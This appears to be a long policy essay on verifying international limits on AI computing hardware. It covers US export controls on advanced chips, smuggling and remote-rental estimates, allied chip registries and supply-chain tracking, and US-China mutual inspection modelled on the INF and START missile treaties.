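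The other part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). With these five additions, such shipments need a license to about 45 countries. Shipments to ordinary customers elsewhere still need no license, so smugglers have an incentive to move to a country not yet on the list. Early press reports also named Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but the final list included neither.

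Shipments to companies with headquarters in the United States don't need this second license if the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the type of product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports will give BIS a good record of how many chips American companies bring into the five countries. But the required information doesn't include serial numbers, so an officer couldn't match a report to the chips on a particular data center floor.

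The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. When BIS considers a license for one of the five countries, it looks at how good that country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with American enforcement. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements. Malaysia therefore has a practical reason to go through with the disclosure law its trade minister announced the same month. A supplier can thus push a buyer to build a national monitoring system it might not have built on its own.

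BIS also tightened its control of chip factories. If the designer of an advanced data center chip isn't on an approved list or in an authorized category, the factory needs a license to send the finished chips anywhere. This makes it harder for a front company to order its own AI chips from TSMC and so stay out of Nvidia's sales records. The rule also affects innocent companies, and Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption.

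The rule may not be entirely legal. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the customer receives no hardware or software. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS already had the authority to impose everything in the rule. The government also put the rule into effect without the usual prior public comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A company that loses business because of the rule could try several arguments in court.

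### Location checks by law or by contract

The November rule relies on paperwork, but Congress has been considering a technical check. The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq reports that in 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act with broad bipartisan support, and senators included a companion version in their annual defense bill. The act would become law only if both chambers passed the same text and the president signed it.

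Nvidia acted first, and on November 30, 2026, it began requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI to use Fleet Intelligence. A private company can do this faster than a government because it only has to change its terms of sale. The requirement will raise the share of Nvidia's chips covered by the tool from below one percent, but it leaves out the big American cloud companies, which own most of the chips.

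The arrangement also puts a seller in charge of checking its own customers. Nvidia loses a sale whenever it cuts off a buyer, and according to The Tech Portal, it lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Nvidia still has a reason to act on what its software finds, since the US government can punish it for illegal sales. But its conflict of interest is a good reason for BIS to receive the readings directly and to send its own officers when something looks wrong. A law like the Chip Security Act would also cover other chipmakers and would be harder to drop than a sales condition.

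The government has also reportedly used a simpler method, hiding trackers in some shipments of AI chips. A tracker can show where a crate went, and smugglers don't know which crates to search for one. Secret checks make sense against criminals, but in a deal between governments they would damage trust, because a host that found one device would wonder what else the supplier had put in its machines.

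### Smuggled chips, rented chips and the Megaspeed dispute

The best-known measure of how much the US system misses is an estimate, cited by Tavenner, that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If the average smuggled chip was about as fast as an H100, these chips make up only 2% or 3% of the world's AI computing power, but they equal about 40% of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China.

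Researchers have to infer the number of smuggled chips from indirect evidence such as court cases and sales records, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. But the conclusion for a treaty doesn't depend much on the exact number. If only a third of the estimated chips had reached China, those 150,000 chips could still fill fifteen hidden clusters of 10,000.

That estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress thinks these could supply a third of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027, up from a quarter a year earlier (Singh 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The November rule may prevent that, but it may have come late, because Chinese AI companies were already trying to reserve capacity at overseas data centers.

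It is hard to tell from an AI model whether its developer used smuggled chips or rented ones. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. DePue made the claim in a social media post, and it needs independent confirmation. If it is true, the companies might have used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia. An enforcement agency would need to know which, because it would use customs officers to find smuggled chips and cloud companies' accounts to find rented ones.

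The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that denies passing Nvidia chips to China, involves both possibilities. Reports disagree on the size of its business. The Tech Portal puts its purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years, while Johnson mentions $12 billion in deals, which may include orders that Nvidia had not yet delivered. If all the money went to chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each, $4.8 billion would buy 120,000 to 160,000 chips and $12 billion would buy 300,000 to 400,000.

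A physical inspection could settle part of this quickly. If a tenth of the chips were gone, about 30 random checks in different servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspectors would need the serial numbers of the chips Nvidia sold to the company, and entry to every site where the company claims to keep them. Getting access on these terms would be harder than doing the checks, which take little time.

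A full count of the chips wouldn't show whether Chinese customers had been using them remotely. Many companies believed renting chips to them this way was legal before November 2026. BIS now maintains that its older rules already required a license if a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, so some that considered their contracts lawful may have to disclose them.

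The Commerce Department has also been criticized for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. Caution is reasonable, because a listing can ruin a company that is only suspected of wrongdoing. But denying further chips is the supplier state's main sanction, and other buyers will judge how serious that threat is by how Washington treats its largest suspects.

### One-way checks, changing terms and rival chips

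Buyers complain that the United States learns where their chips are and who uses them, while they learn nothing about American data centers. This objection is weak if the purpose is to stop smuggling, since the chips the US wants to keep from China are mostly at risk of being smuggled from other countries. It is much stronger if the purpose is to limit AI development. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a system that checks only exports leaves out most of what they have at home. China would be unlikely to accept limits on its own training runs if the system can't detect American ones.

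Other countries don't benefit much from the results. The monthly reports go to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so a third country that wants to know how many chips are in Thailand would have to ask the US government and trust its answer. A supplier could share its records, or let an outside body compare them with what importing countries declare. This would require little new access, because the supplier has already collected the information, but more people would see buyers' commercial secrets.

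The terms can also change without the buyer's consent. Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule after about four months, when governments and companies had already planned around it. The UAE went from tighter controls in 2023 to favorable treatment in 2026, and a later administration could reverse that just as easily. Defenders of the system can answer that speed is useful, because BIS can lower the 12 million limit with a new rule as training comes to need fewer chips, whereas the members of a treaty might negotiate for years. They are right, but they tend to overlook that frequent changes also encourage stockpiling. A buyer who expects stricter terms next year has a reason to buy or reserve as many chips as possible now, which adds to the stock of chips that those terms don't cover.

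The last objection is that controls push other countries to build their own chips. A state that can't buy American chips, or doesn't want American officers in its data centers, will pay more for an alternative, and every sale helps the alternative improve. Nvidia has used a version of this argument for years to defend its sales to China. Supporters of controls can reply that China would have built its own AI chips anyway, and that the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and foundries slow it down. That reply is plausible for China, which has had strategic reasons to want its own supply since before 2022. It is less convincing for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which would probably keep buying from Nvidia if the terms were tolerable.

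US policy has tried to satisfy both sides. According to the Federal Register, BIS has since January 2026 considered licenses for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include the H200. The B200's TPP of about 36,000 is well above the limit. Chinese buyers can therefore get good American chips on American conditions, but not the best ones. BIS has also tried to make the alternatives less attractive. Mondaq reports that in May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, and advised companies to confirm with the supplier that all the necessary permissions existed.

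If rival chips spread, the supplier loses more coverage than it loses market share. Suppose other countries come to make 30% of the world's new AI chips and sell them without conditions. American terms would then reach at most 70% of new chips, and anyone who planned to break an agreement would choose the chips that nobody monitors. To prevent this, the United States would have to persuade the other suppliers to set similar terms.

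## Allied states pooling their monitoring

In bloc monitoring, a group of states shares rules, records or inspectors for its members' chips. This makes sense because the United States can't produce AI chips alone. Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies control essential steps, and their governments can set their own export terms. If they all set the same terms as the United States, a buyer who disliked those terms would have few alternatives outside China.

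The chip registry is the simplest thing to pool. Suppose a Taiwanese company ships 10,000 chips to a server maker in Mexico. If each country keeps its own list, Taiwan records an export, Mexico records an import, and nobody compares the two. In a shared registry, every departure needs a matching arrival. If only 9,600 chips arrive, investigators know that 400 disappeared between Taiwan and Mexico. Members could also add up a company's chips across borders, so one with 9,000 H100s in each of ten member countries could no longer stay under a limit of 10,000.

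If allied states use the same license terms, smugglers gain nothing by looking for the most lenient member. If members also accept each other's audits, a data center would face one audit instead of one from each country that supplied part of its equipment. But the bloc then depends on its weakest auditor, because a company with something to hide will keep its chips in that auditor's country. Members could reduce this risk by sending multinational teams to recheck a random sample of each other's audits.

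Members can also control the production chain jointly. The United States can stop a cheater from buying Nvidia's chips, but the cheater may then look for another designer or try to make its own chips. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan cooperate, they can refuse it the factory time, memory and machines it would need.

### Counting new chips as they leave the factory

| Step | Who controls it | What monitors can count |
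|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) for the most advanced; ASML and Nikon (Japan) for an older type | Machines, by serial number and factory |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) for nearly all advanced chips | Silicon wafers processed |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Memory stacks shipped |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips, one by one |
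| Server assembly | Many firms, including Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (United States) | Chips in each server, and the server's destination |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the older type uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The machines' locations show where advanced chips can be made, though not how many, and even the locations can be disputed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary told ASML that Washington feared one of its top machines had ended up in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there.

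At the chip factory, monitors can count wafers and estimate the output:

usable chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield,

where the yield is the share of chips that work. About 63 chips the size of an H100 fit on a standard wafer. At a yield of 80%, 20,000 wafers give about a million usable chips. If the auditors know only that the yield was between 75% and 80%, they can't tell whether about 63,000 chips are missing or never worked. Wafer counts are therefore better as a cross-check than as the main record.

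High-bandwidth memory provides another cross-check. An H100 has five stacks of it, so five million stacks are enough for at most a million H100s. If the packaging plants report only 900,000 chips, the other 500,000 stacks have to be accounted for. They may be in storage, faulty, or in 100,000 unreported chips. The memory makers and TSMC are different companies in different countries, so they would have to coordinate to make false reports match.

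Packaging is the best stage at which to register an AI chip, because the chip is first complete when packaging joins its logic and memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the type of packaging these chips need and has no competitor of comparable scale or yield. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore register most AI chips made outside China.

After that, the chips spread among many server makers, distributors and resellers. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored facility. The registry could list a chip as "in transit" until an inspection or a location check confirmed its arrival, and raise an alarm if confirmation took more than, say, 60 days.

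Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to be enough for new chips today, provided that production stops at any factory that monitors can't track. An allied bloc can stop production only at its members' factories, so it couldn't do so at one in Shanghai.

### Chips already sold

Tracking chips from the factory misses those sold before the tracking begins. Suppose the world has 20 million untracked H100-equivalents when a bloc starts tracking, and the bloc's factories add 10 million tracked ones in the first year, 15 million in the second and 20 million in the third. Tracked chips would then make up almost 70% of the total. But the 20 million untracked ones would still exist, apart from those that had broken, and a violator needs only a small fraction of them.

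Members could account for some older chips by requiring companies to register them before buying new ones or having anything repaired. Most companies would comply because they need both. Smugglers wouldn't, but they would have to keep their chips running without official repairs.

### Chips made in China

China's own production is a bigger gap, because it grows every year. Chinese factories can't get EUV machines, so they make advanced chips on DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that their stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses such machines to make AI chips like Huawei's Ascend 950. The yield is only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst told the newspaper that Chinese firms can't shrink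 their circuits any further with their current tools.

Nobody outside China can count the chips made there as they leave the factory. Outsiders can use the same formula as an auditor at TSMC, but they have to guess the number of wafers. At a 40% yield, a wafer gives about 25 usable chips of the H100's size, so a guess that is off by 1,000 wafers a month is off by about 300,000 chips a year. For comparison, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since, given how many chipmaking machines China has bought.

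Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such a factory would be too large and complex. That is reassuring about most countries, but China doesn't need to hide its factories. SMIC is known to make AI chips, but it is unclear how many it makes and where they go.

A bloc's control of the supply chain may also not last. Ansari warns that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for monitoring is getting shorter, while some of the hardware for a treaty still needs years of research. If a bloc waits for perfect technology, more of the world's chips may by then come from factories outside its control.

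### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how allied export controls could become a monitoring system. His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that followed the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Members would also have to regulate large training runs at home and track their own chips, so the United States would face obligations that its current export controls don't impose on it.

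Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases. The first gives every advanced chip a unique identifier and sets up a registry. He thinks this could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That is a practical start, but it leaves out Oracle, one of the five largest owners of AI chips, and the chip designer AMD. TSMC's reports would show how many chips it made for AMD, but not where AMD sold them.

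The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip disappears, the last company on record is liable, so a distributor would insist on a signed transfer when handing chips to a reseller. Inspectors would also audit randomly chosen companies, from factories to data centers. Belfield reasons that they don't need to check every chip, since a frontier training run takes so many. This is true if the goal is to detect the loss of tens of thousands of chips, but random audits would rarely detect the loss of a few dozen.

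In the third phase, members require security features in the chips. Besides location verification, Belfield lists limits on how fast chips can exchange data, a permit that the chip must keep renewing to work, and a lock that opens only when several parties approve a training run. In the last phase, members withhold advanced chips from any state that doesn't take part in the agency.

Belfield thinks states would join mainly out of a shared concern about the risks of frontier AI, since an unsafe system trained elsewhere could harm them too. They would also want to stop other countries from becoming "compute havens", whose weak rules would attract AI developers as tax havens attract money. Once the agreement existed, even reluctant states would have a reason to join, since they would want to keep their access to advanced chips. The agreement would need few active members at first, because the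 companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield considers the objection that withholding chips encourages smuggling and gives excluded countries a reason to build their own industry. He answers that existing controls already have these effects, and that smuggling was small according to most assessments in 2024. The later estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in two years weakens this answer. He also considers the objection that the agreement would divide the world into states that may have the technology and states that may not, as the NPT does, and accepts that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent this.

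It is also unclear who would enforce the rules against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying American companies, but Belfield points out in another context that America's East Asian allies depend on it for their defense against China. These allies would probably tolerate a good deal of American cheating before risking that protection.

### Partnerships and pressure

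In *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) proposes a looser arrangement. The United States would keep the most advanced AI training at home and with its closest allies, while supplying other partners with enough computing power for less advanced work. Each country or small group would have a separate partnership. Australia and Britain would help with frontier AI through AUKUS, their security pact with the United States. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would host secure data centers under safeguards that keep them from overtaking the United States, and Brazil and India would get agreements tailored to their ambitions.

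These partnerships could spread good security standards quickly, but they wouldn't by themselves create a monitoring bloc. Each partner would answer to the US government and wouldn't necessarily see the other partners' records. This matters because the partnerships could involve many chips. Egan reports that the US deal with the UAE would allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If all were B200s, they would add more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year, about as many as Epoch AI attributes to all of China. Brazil or India would have to rely on the US for information about where those chips were.

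The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would put more pressure on allies to make their controls on chipmaking equipment as strict as American ones. It would ban sales of advanced DUV machines to China and restrict sales and servicing for five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If allies didn't adopt equivalent rules in time, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

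Reports of the deadline differ because there are two versions of the MATCH Act. The Senate version gives allies 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, and the House version gives them 240 days, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X that opposes the act. The act's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill in December 2026.

The MATCH Act could reduce the number of AI chips made where the bloc can't count them, though it doesn't require anyone to count chips. Its most effective target is probably the servicing of chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. New sales matter less in the short term, because two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled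 enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

Opponents doubt this would last. Chinese companies could take the machines apart, copy them and hire ASML's local staff. The allies might also lose information under a service ban, since engineers who maintain a machine probably have some idea of how heavily its owner uses it.

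The Dutch government calls the bill's reach into other countries unacceptable. Its foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing in November that the Netherlands was working to block the bill's passage, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). ASML expects about a fifth of its sales this year to come from China. It could also face penalties there for following US restrictions, because China has adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

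The Dutch have tightened their own controls after American pressure. Pressure may work again, but a monitoring bloc would also need Dutch officials to keep accurate records and report problems promptly for years. They will do this better if they helped write the rules.

### Pax Silica

The most obvious candidate for a bloc is Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centers. It began in December 2025 and had 24 member countries by June 2026, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

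Pax Silica's founding text does not require members to declare where chips are, keep a registry or admit inspectors. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the original wording, in which members sought to build data centers free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government website omits this phrase. It also replaces "coordinating" with "cooperation" in the passage on enforcing members' policies to protect sensitive technologies.

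In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full. They agreed that they share the task of protecting sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer, and resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups include one on supply chain cooperation and one on AI security. Either could take up a chip registry, but the declaration doesn't mention one. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, so a registry limited to the ten signatories would lack the main manufacturer of AI chips and the only maker of EUV machines.

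Pax Pass, a planned platform for members that ship valuable AI products through Panama, is the closest Pax Silica comes to tracking goods. An American official announced the platform in June, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Even if it recorded every chip on that route, it would miss chips that travel by air or through other ports.

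Pax Silica could still become a monitoring bloc, because its members already meet regularly and include most of the countries that matter for monitoring. But the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds that the initiative focuses less on restricting access to AI than the Biden administration's policies did, and more on deals. Members that joined for investment may not want inspectors.

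### Two regional inspectorates for nuclear material

Two groups of states have gone much further with nuclear material. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, began with six countries under a treaty signed in 1957. Companies that handle civil nuclear material report directly to the European Commission, whose inspectors have a right of access to their sites, records and staff. The Commission can also penalize companies directly, including by taking away their nuclear material. A government that wanted to hide a diversion of material would therefore have to deceive officials who don't work for it.

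This convinced Euratom's allies sooner than its rivals. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom safeguard nuclear material supplied by the US, while the Soviet Union objected that Western Europe was inspecting itself. Under a 1973 agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to verify Euratom's findings with its own inspections, which gave outsiders evidence that didn't come from Euratom's members.

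Euratom's inspectors have no authority over nuclear material intended for defense. The same exemption would be more damaging for AI chips. Other countries knew that France had nuclear weapons, but they might not know what AI systems a military was training in its data centers. A state that wanted to break an agreement on AI would therefore have good reason to do it there.

Argentina and Brazil had both enriched uranium outside international inspection, and each suspected the other. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. This made its findings more credible, because an inspector from a former rival has little reason to overlook a problem. Outsiders could still worry that the two countries would cover for each other, so both also accepted IAEA inspections under an agreement they signed the same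 year.

A chip inspectorate could copy much of this. Companies would report directly to a shared office, inspectors would never check their own country, and an outside body would repeat some of the checks. The first two measures alone would help members trust one another, but rivals would need the outside body's checks to trust the members.

### What the bloc looks like from outside

China would learn little from a bloc's internal inspections, and even a completely honest bloc would have no way to show China that it was honest. If Dutch and Japanese inspectors certified that every American cluster was on the register, China would have to trust two American allies, knowing that all the bloc's members had an interest in staying ahead of it.

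Beijing may also see the bloc as an attempt to contain it. After the San Francisco Declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The State Department had said that Pax Silica wasn't meant to isolate any one country. That claim is hard to reconcile with the original text about "countries of concern", and it would be harder to defend if the same allies stopped servicing Chinese factories.

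This makes it harder to turn a bloc into a wider agreement. Each new restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips and keep its production figures secret, so the bloc may learn more about its members' chips but less about China's. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least let China regain access to advanced chips if it accepted verified safeguards. That offer is attractive only if China believes the members will honor it, and it becomes less attractive as Chinese chips improve.

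Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because members would fear espionage. Such a bloc could make its figures more credible by publishing totals and letting inspectors from neutral countries choose sites at random. But unless it admits inspectors Beijing trusts, China will have to rely mainly on its own satellites and spies to check them.

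## Two rival states inspecting each other

If China distrusts inspectors from America's allies, it could send its own and admit American ones in return. The United States and China are the obvious pair for reciprocal inspection, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and China is the main rival with a chip industry of its own. They have no such arrangement today, but they could copy the tested procedure that the United States and the Soviet Union began using in 1988 to inspect each other's missiles.

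### How the missile treaties worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. START I (1991) limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and New START (2010) did the same for the United States and Russia.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each side | None of the banned missiles | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
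| Short-notice inspections per year | 20 for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five | 28 | 18 |
| Inspectors living beside a missile factory | Up to 30, for 13 years | Yes | No |
| Commission for disputes | Special Verification Commission | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
| End | US withdrawal in 2019 | Expired in 2009 | Expired in February 2026 |

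Under each treaty, the two sides first exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers at each site, and inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists. Under New START, each side updated its list every six months, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and reported most changes within five days. Over the life of that treaty, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices and carried out 328 inspections.

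The inspecting side chose which site to visit and kept its choice secret until shortly before the inspection. Under the INF Treaty, it had to announce a visit at least 16 hours before its team landed, but it named the site only afterward. The host then had nine hours to bring the team there. New START also required the host to stop moving missiles at a site within an hour of hearing that inspectors had chosen it.

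Inspectors monitored missile factories more closely. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans installed a machine that X-rayed part of the missile inside its canister. The X-ray let them tell the two types apart without seeing the rest of the design.

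The treaties also barred each country from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding its missiles from them. For a few years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the roofs at an SS-25 base and roll out the launchers so that satellites could photograph them.

### The same steps for chips

A chip agreement could begin in the same way. Each side would list its sites above the agreed size, with the number and models of chips at each. Instead of handing over every serial number, it could give the other side a hash of the serial numbers at each site, and reveal the numbers only when inspectors came to check a random sample there.

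Notices of movement are harder because there are so many chips. If the United States had ten million chips and 5% moved each year for sale, repair or replacement, reporting each move separately would take about 1,400 notices a day. The parties could require immediate notice only for shipments of more than, say, 500 chips, and report smaller ones in the next six-monthly update. A violator might then send 499 at a time, but the updated totals would still have to match.

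The inspection quota would probably have to be much larger than New START's. That treaty allowed 18 visits a year to about 35 Russian sites, so American inspectors could see roughly half of them every year. If the United States declared 300 AI sites and China declared 60, 18 visits each would let Chinese inspectors see 6% of the American sites and American inspectors see 30% of the Chinese ones. China would have a good case for a larger quota, and American companies would complain that they were revealing more than their competitors.

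Eighteen random visits a year would still be a deterrent to widespread cheating. If chips were missing from 20 of the 300 American sites, inspectors would have a 72% chance of visiting at least one of them. If chips were missing from only one site, the chance would be 6%. Inspectors could improve these odds by visiting the largest sites more often, since those hold most of the chips.

None of the three treaties gave either side an unrestricted right to enter buildings it suspected. START I allowed inspections at a short list of suspect sites, and the host could refuse requests to visit others. This was tolerable for missiles, which need bases and launchers that satellites can often see. The gap would matter much more for chips, since a warehouse can hold 10,000 of them. A chip agreement would therefore need some challenge inspections, perhaps with their own quota. If each side had five a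 year, it would have to save them for its best leads and couldn't use them to tour the other's industry.

A commission would handle disputes, such as how many H100-equivalents a new chip counts as or whether a host has adequately explained missing chips. It would be busier than its predecessors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

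### Which kinds of inspection states have accepted

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to compare 99 ways of verifying compliance in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. The researchers think this is because two governments can organize visits to each other fairly easily, while hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate.

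In the data, only two-party treaties forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means (ten clauses) or ban concealment (seven clauses). A chip agreement could include both kinds of clause, for example by forbidding owners to put roofs over large cooling equipment.

The data offer less support for permanent monitoring equipment. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report automatically, eight to nine times as often as rivals who inspected each other. Rivals may have distrusted devices the other side left behind, or they may not have needed them for missiles. Either way, putting American monitoring hardware in Chinese data centers, or the reverse, would have little precedent.

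These figures cover only treaties that states signed, so they can't show which inspection demands made other negotiations fail. Many of the two-party treaties are also between Washington and Moscow, which had decades to get used to each other. The figures are good evidence that mutual inspection can work between enemies, but weaker evidence that the United States and China would accept it.

### How the missile inspections ended

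INF inspections stopped in 2001, when the thirteen-year inspection period ended, but the missile ban continued. In 2014, based on its own intelligence, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, 18 years after either side last had the right to inspect.

New START's inspections also ended before the treaty did. The two sides suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had proposed that both sides keep the warhead limits for another year, but it says it got no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. In February 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing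 drastic for six months, which would have ended in August.

Disputes unrelated to compliance can disrupt inspections between rivals. A conflict over Taiwan could disrupt a chip agreement as the war in Ukraine disrupted New START. A long interruption would also be more dangerous than under a missile treaty, because chip stocks grow much faster than missile forces change. After three years without inspections, the old baseline would be nearly useless. The parties would need a fallback, such as cameras that keep running when inspectors can't travel.

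The US demand that China join any new nuclear agreement also suggests that two states will accept equal limits only while no third state threatens to overtake them.

### What an inspector learns

The access inspectors need to verify a declaration often lets them learn secrets too. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about the security apparatus that protected him. Foreign governments could have used that knowledge to attack his regime. A state may therefore resist inspectors even if it has no forbidden weapons.

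The United States had the same worry during the INF negotiations. It first demanded inspections at any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree, American agencies and weapons companies realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and Washington withdrew the demand.

How much an inspection of AI chips reveals depends on what the inspectors are checking. If they only count chips, they will learn how large a cluster is, how it is cooled and perhaps how it is wired. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more ambitious agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. To check those declarations, a monitor might ask for records of how heavily the chips are used and what data they send each other. Those records could show how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do national-security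 work and how a leading laboratory runs its experiments.

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. A state that fears its rival will extract secrets from the data will provide less of it, which makes the rival less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the first state's fear of losing secrets. Better AI analysis strengthens both sides' fears because it can find both violations and secrets in sparse data. The state providing the data also has to worry about what its rival could learn from old records with future software.

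This is a serious problem for checks on use, but less so for checks on the location of large sites, which satellites can already see. Harack and colleagues make the general point that there is no tradeoff if a rival's intelligence services already know everything an inspection would reveal. The tradeoff is worst for small and military sites, which satellites are also least able to check.

Some measures can limit what inspectors learn. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them but not study them. A data center operator could likewise cover cables and network equipment and leave only the chips' identifiers readable. Inspectors could also bring two identical reading devices and let the host choose one for its engineers to take apart, then use the other. If the dismantled device contains no hidden spying equipment, the other probably doesn't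 either.

### Ways to check use without seeing the work

For agreements on how chips are used, Harack and colleagues propose combining simple monitoring devices with a data center that both sides trust. The devices in an American data center, for example, would sit on the network cables, compute hashes of the data passing through, and send China only the hashes.

Later, the American operator would send the data itself, encrypted, to the jointly trusted data center. Computers there would recompute the hashes to confirm that the operator had not changed the data. They would then run China's tests, which could also stay secret from the Americans, report only whether the work complied with the rules, and delete the data. In another version, security features already built into some AI chips would produce the hashes.

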